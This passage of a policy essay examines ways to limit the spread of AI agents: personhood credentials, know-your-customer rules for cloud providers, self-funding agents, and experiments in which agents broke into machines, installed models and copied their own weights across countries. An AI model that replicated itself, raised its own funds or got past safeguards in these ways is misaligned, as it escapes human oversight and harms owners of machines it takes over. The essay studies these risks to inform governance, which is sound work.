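Adler and colleagues also suggest that people could use their credentials to vouch for AI agents. A website could then check that a real person is behind an agent and see which agents belong to the same person, without learning her name. If one of the agents caused harm and she did nothing about it, the website could suspend her, and she would be unable to vouch for agents there for some time. The credential alone wouldn't identify her to someone who wanted to sue her over the harm.

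### What credentials would limit

Credentials of this kind would limit the number of adopters, because nobody could invent extra people, but they would not by themselves limit how many copies each person runs.

Adler and colleagues want several issuers so that no single one controls who can take part, which means each person could hold several credentials. They also mention that a website might allow up to three accounts per credential. The table shows how such limits multiply, using invented numbers except for the three accounts.

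| Rule | Maximum for one person |
|---|---|
| One credential from each of 3 issuers | 3 credentials |
| 3 accounts per credential | 9 accounts at one company |
| 10 copies per account | 90 copies at one company |
| The same rules at 20 companies | 1,800 copies |

The company has to set the limit of ten copies per account itself, and nobody could check the total of 1,800. Each company could count a person's copies on its own service, but the system is designed to prevent companies from linking her pseudonyms. A limit across all services, such as Alice's five agents in total, would require the companies to share some record of her copies. They could perhaps use one common pseudonym per person just for starting agents, but this would weaken her privacy by letting them link all her agents to one another.

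Even so, limiting the number of adopters would help against mass fraud. At nine accounts per person, the group that opened 100,723 Heroku accounts would have needed the credentials of about 11,200 people. If each person charged $50, the group would have paid about $560,000, compared with $26,000 for one US phone verification per account at the average price.

People might well sell verified accounts. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", where people use their credentials to verify accounts and then hand the accounts to AI systems. They expect such farms to appear if a website lets one credential verify any number of accounts. Limiting the number of accounts per credential would force buyers to keep finding new sellers, but people who don't want agents of their own would lose little by selling.

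Accounts with verified identities are already for sale. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a wholesaler of TikTok accounts that advertises some as having passed China's real-name check. The advertisement suggests that sellers expect people to pay for these accounts, though it doesn't prove that the accounts work.

Adler and colleagues propose limiting credential sales by making credentials expire or by requiring holders to confirm regularly that they are still the rightful owners. A buyer would then need the seller's help at each renewal. Frequent renewals would make selling less practical but would also inconvenience everyone else.

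A credential also can't show who uses an account after sign-up. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a website may have trouble telling whether a verified user has handed her account to an agent. In the earlier example, Alice's account would have stayed verified while BobClaw used it to rent a server as she slept. The company could ask for her credential for each new copy, but this would bring back the interruptions that make approving every copy impractical.

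### Exclusion, privacy and power

Adler and colleagues discuss several objections to their proposal, including that credentials could exclude people. About 850 million people have no official identity document, and refugees may find it especially hard to get or keep a credential. Adler and colleagues reply that issuers need not rely on government documents, and that credentials could even give access to people who have no digital identity now. They also suggest that websites make credentials optional and require them only for additional features.

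If an adoption requirement relied on credentials to identify adopters, the credentials could not be optional. Anyone without one could not start an agent and would have to ask someone else to adopt one for them. This would exclude people who have done nothing wrong and make the records less accurate, since the adopter on record would not be the person using the agent.

Another objection is that people may speak less freely because they fear their activity will be traced to them, even if the cryptography prevents this. Adler and colleagues argue that the alternative could be worse, because websites overwhelmed by AI accounts may start to demand legal identification. They mention a Chinese proposal for a national system that would link online activity to legal identities. Their credentials would avoid that link, but would not stop companies from tracking people in other ways, such as through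 their browsers. A dishonest website could also pretend to renew someone's credential and ask for a photo of her ID.

The objection about power is harder to answer. A hostile government could stop dissidents from getting credentials. A company could suspend someone for accidentally breaking a rule, and she could not open a new account. Adler and colleagues recommend independent audits, public source code, clear rules and storing as little personal data as possible. They also want there to be several issuers, so that someone who distrusts one can use another.

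But every additional issuer weakens the limit on adopters, because it lets a person hold another credential and because it might be dishonest. Adler and colleagues warn that an issuer could create fraudulent credentials for its own use. If companies accepted them, that issuer could invent as many adopters as it wanted, which is the problem Douceur described. A single issuer would make the number of adopters easier to limit and audit, but it could also block any person from adopting an agent.

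## Know-your-customer rules for computing power

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks to establish who their customers are. Banks have no universal credential to rely on, so they use identity documents, company registers and their own enquiries. Researchers and the US government have proposed similar rules for cloud providers, the companies that rent out computers. Every agent has to run on a computer, so such rules could ensure that an identified person or company rents the machines agents use.

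### What banks have to do

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes the know-your-customer rules for American banks. A bank must verify each customer's identity and assess how much risk the customer poses. If the customer is a company, the bank must also identify its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. The bank looks more closely at riskier customers, monitors accounts after they open, and reports suspicious activity to the Treasury's financial crime agency, FinCEN.

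Criminals can move money to whichever country checks least, so banks' know-your-customer rules depend on international cooperation. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989, sets common standards. It also publishes a list of countries that fail to apply them, and its members' banks are supposed to be more careful with customers from those countries.

The duty to keep monitoring customers would help with AI agents, since someone else may take over an account after sign-up. A bank that sees a customer's behaviour change has to ask why.

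### Applying the rules to cloud providers

Egan and Heim wanted the US government to know who was training the most powerful AI models. Under their scheme, a provider would identify any company that wanted a very large amount of computing power, along with its directors and beneficial owners. They suggested a threshold of roughly the computing power used to train GPT-4, a leading model at the time, whose training cost an estimated $50 million. Providers already bill by the hour for each chip, so they could measure usage without looking at a customer's data. A customer who reached 50% or 80% of the threshold would trigger a warning.

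The provider would keep records of whom it had served or turned away, and would report customers who matched a high-risk profile defined by the government. Warning signs would include unclear funding and ties to a country of concern. The government could order the provider to pause or end a customer's access, but it can't cut off access to a chip that someone has already bought and taken abroad.

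The proposal does not cover the computing power used to run models after training, and it mentions agents only in a footnote. In that footnote, Egan and Heim imagine an AI model that behaves like a worm and seeks more computing power, perhaps to replicate itself. They write that providers should make sure anyone who gets access is a legitimate legal entity. This comes close to an adoption requirement, because an agent is not a legal entity and would need a person or company to be the customer.

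In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) expanded the idea, arguing that providers could protect AI models from theft, keep records, verify what customers are doing and enforce rules, for example by shutting down an AI system that spreads like a computer worm. They rated closing a customer's account as highly feasible because providers already do it. Providers can't yet stop a particular model wherever it runs, because they can't see which model a customer is using without inspecting the customer's code or data.

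Providers can tell more about large workloads from the outside. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips working together in a fairly steady pattern. Heim and colleagues cite research in which a classifier identified the type of AI workload with 95% accuracy from technical measurements. They caution that the researchers generated most of the workloads themselves, and that a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer.

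*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using KYC to make a pause in AI development possible. Providers would have to verify customers before giving them computing power above a set level. This proposal also focuses on training.

### US rules from 2021 to 2026

The US government first acted because foreign hackers were renting American servers, using them for attacks and quickly moving to new ones. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, an executive order by President Trump (January 2021), told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities. An October 2023 order by President Biden called for providers to also report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. It set the initial threshold at 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as a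 multiplication).

The department proposed rules to implement both orders in January 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would require providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and make sure that foreign resellers did the same. The department could also order providers to bar or restrict accounts for a foreign person with a pattern of malicious use, or for customers from a whole country if enough people there misused American servers. A provider with a good programme against abuse could apply for an exemption from the identity checks.

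These identity checks had no minimum amount of computing power, so a foreigner renting even one small server would have had to prove her identity. An American would not have had to, however many servers he rented. Slack, Duffy and colleagues point out in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that the definition of cloud services was broad enough to include proxy services and domain name resolution.

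The proposal stalled. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the AI reports but left the 2021 order in place. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025.

Attention then moved to China's use of American chips. The US restricted exports of advanced chips, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in another country. The department had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

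The Remote Access Security Act would give the department clear authority over such rentals. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) announced a companion bill in December 2025. That bill was still awaiting a Senate vote on 30 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026). The act would leave the department to decide which chips, customers and uses to control. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

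The department went ahead under its existing powers. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to some data centres. It covers those that provide a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chips' combined speed. It applies to a single data centre or to several that work as one. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or risk losing access to future exports.

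The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including who owns or controls them. These checks are meant to find out whether a company is connected to a restricted country, not to identify the person behind each account. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, so it may still change.

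The EU's AI Act also has a computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which it classes a model as a possible systemic risk. The threshold does not determine whether a cloud provider has to check a customer who rents a server to run the model.

### Thresholds far above one agent

In the earlier example, Alice's second agent ran on a small rented server and used a model hosted elsewhere. The table shows whether each measure would require the server company to check her identity.

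| Measure | Customers checked | Threshold | Status | Would it cover Alice's server? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's scheme | Companies training the largest models | About the computing power used to train GPT-4 | Proposal from 2023 | No |
| Commerce Department's identity checks | Foreign cloud customers | None | Proposed in 2024, not enacted by March 2025 | Only if she is foreign |
| Commerce Department's AI reports | Foreign customers training large models | 10²⁶ operations | Underlying order revoked in 2025 | No |
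| Remote Access Security Act | To be decided | To be decided | Passed the House, awaiting a Senate vote in July 2026 | Unlikely, given its focus on advanced chips |
| November 2026 rule | Companies tied to China, Macau or other embargoed countries | 12 million units of processing performance | In force | No |

Alice's server doesn't need an AI chip, since the model runs elsewhere. Heim and colleagues leave services that offer ready-made models out of their scheme, though they say similar duties could apply to those services. For agents like hers, the company providing the model is better placed to check identity, since it sees every request the agent sends.

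An agent that runs its own weights needs more computing power, but still far less than the thresholds. Suppose it uses an open-weight model with 30 billion trained numbers, and reads and writes 10 million tokens (short pieces of text) a day, which would make it a busy agent. Running a model takes roughly two operations per trained number for each token. The agent therefore uses:

2 × 30 billion × 10 million = 6 × 10¹⁷ operations a day

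At that rate, one agent would take about 450,000 years to use 10²⁶ operations. Ten thousand agents would take about 46 years, and a million would take five and a half months. Even then, the 2023 order would not have required a report, because its threshold counted only operations used for training.

The November 2026 rule has a much lower threshold. An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, scores nearly 16,000 on the rule's measure, so the threshold equals about 760 of these chips. By comparison, Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would take about 60,000 H100s. Their estimate implies that each chip performs about 1.9 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a day, enough to run about 30 of the agents in this example. A data centre could therefore run about 23,000 agents for Chinese companies before the new licence requirement applied. The real number could be several times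 lower, because running a model usually uses a chip less efficiently than training does. The rule sets no limit for customers with no link to a restricted country.

Small models are also improving quickly. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, analysed test results for more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to reach a given score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Developers sometimes tune models to do well on these tests, so the scores may overstate what small models can do in practice.

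Puri also estimated how much computing power someone would need for several kinds of online fraud and disinformation, using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Most of these campaigns would need only one consumer-grade or older data-centre chip, and ten older chips, costing a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough for all of them. The estimates cover producing text, images and audio, so they don't show that small models can run such a campaign unaided or work as capable agents.

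Lowering the threshold far enough to include such uses would affect many ordinary customers. Puri compared the campaigns with common business and academic work, such as predicting protein structures and transcribing customer service calls. Every legitimate task he examined needed more computing power than any of the campaigns, so a threshold based only on computing power would flag the legitimate tasks first.

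It is also easier to stay below a threshold by splitting up a group of agents than by splitting up a training run. Egan and Heim expect few developers to spread a training run across several providers, because training works best on thousands of closely connected chips. Agents can run separately, so a thousand agents on a thousand small servers may work as well as a thousand in one data centre, and no single server would look unusual.

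An identity check for agents would therefore need to cover small customers too. Egan and Heim briefly suggest a tiered system, with a light check for all cloud customers and a thorough one for those training the largest models. The light check would matter more for limiting the spread of agents, although most of their paper is about the thorough one.

### How well companies follow identity rules

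A know-your-customer law can have little effect for years if regulators don't enforce it, as happened in banking. US regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Then a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports, according to Egan and Heim. Enforcement also made customers more evasive. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some people divided larger sums among several days or accounts, a practice called structuring that is now a crime in the United States.

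The rise in reports shows that penalties can change what banks do, but it doesn't measure how much money laundering the banks prevented, since a bank that fears a fine may also report harmless transactions.

Shell companies, which exist mainly on paper, are another weakness. A provider may verify that a company exists without learning who controls it. Egan and Heim hoped that a US rule taking effect in January 2024 would help, because it required companies to disclose their beneficial owners. But the Treasury has since narrowed that requirement and plans to make the narrower version final, according to Debevoise's *Treasury's 2026 Regulatory Plan* (2026). Cloud providers would then have less official information for checking a company's claims.

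Cloud providers also start from weaker checks than banks do. The Commerce Department received 21 comments on the 2021 order. According to these comments, providers collect no standard set of information from new customers, though most ask for an email address and a means of payment. Some commenters expected identity checks to fail because malicious hackers know how to avoid them. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, supported the goal of keeping hackers off American servers in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), but predicted that the proposed measures would be ineffective.

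Heim and colleagues agree that customers can falsify much of the information that providers now collect, such as names and billing addresses. Usage records are far harder to falsify because the provider itself measures which machines a customer rents and for how long. A provider may therefore know exactly how much computing power an account has used but be wrong about whose account it is.

### Tracing and refusal

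Even if KYC can't limit the number of copies, it could help providers find out who is responsible for an agent and stop serving that person. Suppose an agent on a rented server starts sending fraudulent invoices. The provider can match the server's internet address to an account, but without an identity check, the account may lead only to a disposable email address. An identity check links the account to a person who can explain what the agent was doing, or who may learn for the first time that it is still running.

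The provider could also look for the same person's other servers. If she has rented 200 under her verified name, it can review or suspend them all at once. It would have to find each account separately if she had opened 200 under false names. Checking identity makes it easier to see which servers belong together, though it doesn't reduce the number of servers.

Refusing unverified customers would be most useful against an agent that tries to rent a server with no person behind it. If the provider accepts only verified people and companies, the agent has to borrow, buy or steal an identity, or find a provider that doesn't check. Each option takes effort and may leave evidence. An agent like BobClaw, which uses a willing person's account, would still pass the check.

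A provider could also limit how many servers each verified customer may rent. That still wouldn't limit the number of agents, because one server can run several, and the provider can't count them without looking inside the server. The customer could also rent more servers from another provider. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information to detect this, possibly with a technique that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. They note that US competition law may restrict such sharing, and they recommend official guidance on what it allows.

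### Cost, privacy and displacement

Checking customers is expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that complying with financial crime rules cost financial institutions $40.7 billion in the United States and $274.1 billion worldwide in 2022. They expect their own scheme to cost far less because it would apply to only a handful of customers, each spending tens of millions of dollars. Extending the scheme to everyone who might run an agent would undermine that argument. A provider can afford a lengthy investigation before a $50 million order, but not before renting out a server for a few dollars a month. Small customers would probably get an automated check of an ID document, which is easier to fool than an investigation.

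Broad checks would also affect privacy. A provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them, so even a rule aimed at foreigners could lead it to collect Americans' identity details. Governments may then want access to the records. Heim and colleagues report that in 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts. They add that the EU's highest court has struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States because the agreements didn't protect Europeans' privacy well enough.

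Heim and colleagues would limit the intrusion by having providers keep detailed records themselves and report only suspected violations. This would keep most customers' information out of government databases, but a breach at the provider could still expose it.

Customers who don't want to identify themselves may move elsewhere. Commenters warned the Commerce Department that foreign customers would leave American providers if the department threatened to restrict their accounts. Egan and Heim and the later paper both argue that one country acting alone could drive risky projects to places with less oversight. They suggest that the United States could sell advanced chips only to countries that adopt similar rules.

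That pressure could work for large training runs, which depend on chips that few companies can make. It would work much less well for agents that use a hosted model, because they run on servers that don't need advanced chips and that companies in many countries rent out. KYC rules for cloud providers also wouldn't reach an open-weight model on its owner's computer, because the owner isn't renting computing power.

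## Agents that obtain their own money and servers

Identity rules for cloud providers are designed for customers who are people or companies. An agent with its own money could instead rent a server itself, pay for access to a model and start another agent, which could later do the same. Every copy would have a buyer, but after the first copy the buyer would be another agent.

### What an agent has to earn

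An agent can pay for its own operation if it earns at least as much as it spends. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give a condition that amounts to this:

expected income ≥ cost of the model + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

Failed attempts matter because an agent that completes one job in three has to pay for all three out of a single fee.

Meeting this condition keeps one agent running. To spread, the agent also needs enough left over to start another, including the money the new copy will use before it earns anything. For this route, the reproduction number is roughly:

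R = days running × (daily income − daily cost) ÷ price of starting a copy

The table uses invented figures, with a running cost of $10 a day in every row.

| Case | Daily income | Days before shutdown | Price of starting a copy | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $12 | 60 | $40 | 3 |
| Lower income | $10.50 | 60 | $40 | 0.75 |
| Faster shutdown | $12 | 15 | $40 | 0.75 |
| Costlier start | $12 | 60 | $160 | 0.75 |

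In the last three rows, the agents make a profit but their spread dies out. According to Qu and colleagues, agents persist if new copies start faster than people shut old ones down. This is the same as requiring R to exceed one. In the starting case, an agent pays for a new copy every 20 days and runs for 60 days.

An R of 0.75 may still be too high if people also adopt copies. Adding the 0.6 from adoption in the earlier example would bring the total to 1.35.

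Growth would also reduce each agent's income, because the agents would compete for the same customers. Suppose customers spend $1 million a day on what the agents sell, and the agents share it equally. With the other figures from the starting case, R falls to one at about 94,000 copies, when each agent earns about $10.67 a day. The ceiling then depends on customers' spending, not on how many people want an agent. Even if all the customers are people, they agree to buy a product or service, not to start the copy their money later pays for.

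### What RepliBench measured

In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *RepliBench*, a set of tests of the skills an agent would need to copy itself across the internet. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues divided these skills into four domains: obtaining resources such as money and computing power, copying model weights out of a secured system, starting copies on new machines, and keeping them running for long periods. They wrote 86 tasks in 20 families and reported results for five models, although AISI's announcement gives the number as seven. One task was to open an account with a simulated cloud provider. In another, the agent had to copy itself across a network, and the copy then had to do the same.

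The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on nine when only the hardest versions counted. A task counted as solved if any of ten attempts worked, so a model that succeeds only about 7% of the time on a single attempt would score 50%. Outside a test, failed attempts could alert a provider or use up the agent's money.

The models did well at tasks with clear interfaces, such as renting a suitable machine or sending cryptocurrency. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. But they failed the identity-check task completely and struggled to set up copies that would keep running. AISI concluded that the models would have difficulty using the traditional financial system without human help. It also expected scores on the identity check to rise substantially, because image generators had improved since the test. A check that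 relies on pictures of documents may therefore stop agents only temporarily.

In December 2025, AISI published newer results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 had succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. The models were still better at obtaining money and computing power than at starting copies and keeping them running.

An agent that fails a necessary step in RepliBench probably can't replicate on its own, but one that passes every test might still fail to connect the steps in a real setting. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that even a perfect score would not show that a model would try to copy itself. Some scores may also be too low, because models sometimes stopped early or refused a task after noticing that it was a simulation.

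AISI's blog had listed no newer RepliBench scores by late October 2026, so the public scores are more than a year old and predate today's strongest models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes cyber tests that gave agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters. Agents in those tests left accounts behind on the live internet, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

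### Copying an agent without its weights

An agent that uses a hosted model can skip copying weights, which is one of RepliBench's domains. This is the main concern of *Personality Self-Replicators*, the March 2026 essay with the example of Alice. The essay estimates that an agent's identity files and history together take up at most about a millionth of the space of a large model's weights and upload in about a second.

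The new copy depends on other parties for almost everything else. It needs a company to run the model, a host for the server and a source of money. A free hosting plan or the owner's bank card might cover the first costs, but the author expects that the copy would eventually have to raise money itself.

The author compares these agents to computer viruses and thinks they could run scams, produce spam and use up computing power, but are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. Models that copy their own weights would be more dangerous, because a model able to do that might also be able to take over. Copying identity files takes much less skill, so the author expects to see it sooner. In the comments, the author put the chance of serious harm in 2026 below 20%, excluding scams started by people.

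One commenter, who ran an OpenClaw agent for research, doubted that such agents could spread much yet. The commenter thought that only an expensive leading model would be effective enough, and that agents had little opportunity to pay for one through fraud. The commenter's own agent rarely did anything without asking permission, and the commenter thought its model would not be inclined to spread itself even if someone set it up to do so.

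The author agreed with most of this. But the commenter expected the situation to change within six to nine months, once open-weight models matched the leading models of early 2026, because people can remove an open model's safety training and run it on their own hardware. That forecast was reasonable, at least for hacking skills. In July 2026, AISI found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That finding doesn't show that an open model could run a profitable agent for months.

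Another commenter argued that the agents would be easy to trace, because cryptocurrency payments leave a public record and large numbers of model requests would stand out. The author replied that model providers already process tens of trillions of tokens a day, and that it isn't clear what would distinguish these agents' requests from the rest.

### Would profitable agents evolve?

An earlier essay, *The Inevitable Evolution of AI Agents*, takes the idea further, arguing that an agent that earns more than it spends can survive, one that can survive can replicate, and one that can replicate will evolve. This assumes that agents will become profitable, which the author considers a matter of time. The author calls the essay's scenarios illustrative parables rather than predictions.

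The essay's answer to whether agents could survive on their own was "Not yet", because at the time they still got stuck and needed people to help. Qu and colleagues cite a test in which a leading agent completed only 2.5% of realistic freelance projects. Agents have since improved and become cheaper to run. But if anyone can run a profitable agent, competition will lower what customers pay. In the essay's story, too, thousands of agents saturate the market and some lines die out.

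Qu and colleagues point out that an agent with plenty of money can still stop running if its only host closes its account.

To go from surviving to replicating, an agent needs a surplus and a reason to copy itself. In the essay's example, its human creator supplies the reason by telling it to start a copy whenever its balance exceeds $150 and to give the copy $50. Every later copy could inherit this instruction, much as Alice's agents could inherit her request.

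The agent's earnings in this example are optimistic. It starts with $50, and its first job brings in $40 and costs $30. At $10 profit per job, it would need 15 jobs to reach the $200 it has in the essay after two days and "a few jobs".

Some evidence suggests that agents may trade without being told to. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) describes simulations in which agents needed energy to keep running. Without economic instructions, they produced things of value, exchanged resources and sometimes supported one another. But the researchers designed the environment to allow this, so the simulations don't show that agents could profit from real customers.

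The last step, from replicating to evolving, requires copies to differ in ways that affect their survival and to pass those differences on. Identity files make this easy, because an agent can edit the text before giving it to a copy. In the essay, each agent adds advice based on its own mistakes.

### Projects that promise self-funding agents

Spore.fun comes closest to a real test. The team behind the computing network Phala launched it in December 2024, and Hu and Rong (2025) studied its records and posts and interviewed its developers for *Spore in the Wild*. The project advertised that "AI must be created only by AI" and that agents had to generate their own wealth or shut down. Each agent issued a cryptocurrency token. An agent could create offspring if its token's total market value reached $500,000, and was supposed to shut itself down if the token didn't reach that value in the allotted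 time.

The original agent had two offspring, which had six between them. Those six had four, and those four had one. The average number of offspring per agent therefore rose from two to three, then fell to 0.67, 0.25 and zero. By 18 May 2025, only the original was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet. The numbers are small, but they look more like a brief boom than self-sustaining spread.

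People were also far more involved than the slogan suggested. The money came from traders speculating on the tokens, and demand depended heavily on hype. When automated traders ruined the early launches, the developers changed how later agents issued their tokens. They also had a kill switch for every agent. The agents depended for publicity on the social network X, which could suspend their accounts.

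Hu and Rong also describe Truth Terminal, a chatbot that received $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. This shows that an agent can attract money, but one investor's support is not regular income.

In February 2026, Sigil Wen announced Automaton, which he described as the first AI that "earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human", according to CryptoRank. The project's page, Conway Research's *automaton*, gives the rule "If it cannot pay, it stops existing". In an update on the same page, Wen wrote about buying more servers for the agents, so a person was still expanding the hardware.

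MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, reported more than 18,000 registered agents within days and a related token briefly worth more than $11 million. Neither figure measures whether any agent covered its costs. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* reports that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied to Wen, "Bro, this is wrong". He objected to removing AI from human feedback, which criticizes the goal but isn't evidence about whether it works.

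Agents in other projects had trouble earning any money. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, reported that his publication, Futurism, received more than a dozen emails in six weeks from agents on a platform called iLands, and that most of them essentially asked for money. One agent wrote that it had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20 and that its service had received no orders in 26 days.

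Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* describes an AI that runs a business with a target of $10,000 in 60 days. It had earned nothing by the second day, which is too early to judge, but the website of a similar business mentioned in its log still showed no revenue after about 200 days.

The market for services that agents can buy is also small. AgentMarketIndex's *How AI agent services make money* lists 96,056 services with measured use. In the 30 days to 2 December 2026, that use was worth $74,931 at list prices, or about 78 cents per service. Qu and colleagues cite one model developer's figure of about a dollar an hour to run an agent. At that rate, $74,931 would keep about 100 agents running continuously for those 30 days. The index multiplies calls by the advertised price, so the services may have received less. It also leaves out other work that agents do for people.

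None of these projects has shown a line of agents that pays for its own copies by selling goods or services. Such a line could still exist, since people running one for fraud would have good reason to keep it secret.

### Who is paying

Payment is a human act only if a person has to make it. If an agent pays from its own wallet, no person has to consider whether the copy is worth having. The price then limits spread only by making copies more expensive, as in the table's last row, and a sufficiently profitable agent can pay it.

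*The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a payment system that would let agents hold and spend their own funds, because otherwise they "remain dependent on human sponsors". An adoption requirement would preserve that dependence. A purchase would count as adoption only if an identified person were responsible for the money and authorised the copy. Without these conditions, one deposit could pay for a whole lineage of agents.

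Who controls the money also affects whether anyone can stop further copying. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements. If all the copies share a wallet with the developer, the developer can withdraw the funds. If each copy has its own wallet, the developer may have no control and receive nothing. In the third arrangement, copies keep their own wallets but send part of their surplus to the developer. Qu and colleagues expect agents that pay their developers to appear first, because developers have a reason to build them. The first self-funding agents may therefore have a developer who profits from them and whom regulators could hold responsible.

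People also keep some control through the companies that agents depend on. An agent needs a model, a server and a way to pay, and losing any one of them stops it unless it can find a replacement. In a small example from Rogue Agents' *What does it actually cost to run AI agents* (2026), the business, a team of AI agents with one human founder, ran out of hosting credits on 20 October. Its live website could not be updated until the founder paid for a better plan the next day. The business in Running Unattended also relied on a person, who set up the accounts and prepaid card it started with.

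An agent with copies at several providers would be harder to stop this way. Qu and colleagues argue that central control affects how common self-funding agents are, but not whether they exist. But an adoption requirement is meant to limit how many copies run, so making such agents rare would achieve much of its purpose.

The companies that run the most capable models have the most influence over these agents while few other models are good enough to power them. *Personality Self-Replicators* calls these companies a "very powerful point of intervention" for this reason. As open-weight models improve, an agent can use one on a rented server without the developer's permission. Stopping the agent would then depend on the server company and its identity checks.

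## Copies made by moving weights or taking over machines

A company that rents out servers can turn away an agent with no identified customer behind it, but it has no chance to do so when an agent breaks into a machine that somebody already owns or rents and installs a copy there. The machine's owner has not adopted the copy and may never learn of it. If the agent copies its model's weights to that machine, the copy can also run without the model's developer.

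### How weights leave a developer's control

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can enforce an adoption requirement on every agent that uses the model, because the agents' requests must go through those servers. It can also cut agents off later. In 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to end all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. Nobody could carry out such an order for a model once outsiders had its weights.

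Anyone who has a model's weights can run them without contacting the developer. Someone may have stolen the weights, or the model may have copied them out itself (self-exfiltration). Better security might have prevented either. In an open release, the developer deliberately gives the weights to everyone and can't recall them. A licence might require people to adopt each copy they start, but nothing in the weights would enforce it.

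Some openly released models are now good at breaking into computers. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, can build a complete cyberattack without human help. In their simulated tests, attackers got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The team works for Anthropic, a competitor, but the US government's AI testing centre also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. Zhipu could add an adoption check to its own online service, but not to weights already downloaded.

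After a model is openly released, how far copies spread depends on whether agents can get into other machines, whether those machines can run the model, and whether anyone notices. Four experiments between March 2025 and October 2026 tested parts of this.

### Copying and breaking in

In March 2025, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the simplest case. They gave each of 32 systems access to a second machine and asked it to get a working copy of itself running there, without explaining how. Each system had ten trials, and eleven of the 32 succeeded. Larger models tended to do better, with success rising from 10% at 14 billion parameters (trained numbers) to 70% at 123 billion.

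In May 2026, the research group Palisade Research added a break-in to this kind of test. For *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to break into a second machine through a flawed web application and set up a model there. An attempt counted as a success if the new model answered requests. The table shows the results for two families of models, and its success rates exclude refusals.

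| Model doing the copying | Released | Refusals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 0 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 43 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4 of 40 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 of 50 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 42 of 127 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 46 of 82 | 33% |

These models installed an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B, rather than copying themselves, because their own weights stay on their developers' servers. The rise from 6% to 81% came entirely from better installation. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 attempts but got Qwen working in only two. Opus 4.6 gained control in 35 of 36 attempts and got Qwen working in 29. The targets were so easy to break into that the experiment could hardly have shown any improvement in hacking.

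The open-weight models did copy their own weights. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of the attempts it didn't refuse, and the larger Qwen3.5-122B in 19%. Counting refusals as failures lowers these rates to 27% and 7%.

A copy could also make the next copy. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to the United States, then Finland, then India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Nobody intervened after the first instruction, and the researchers stopped the run after the third copy. This shows that a chain of copies is possible, but not how often one would succeed. In separate tests of Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 19% for the first step, 9% for the second and 6% for the third, with different targets at each step.

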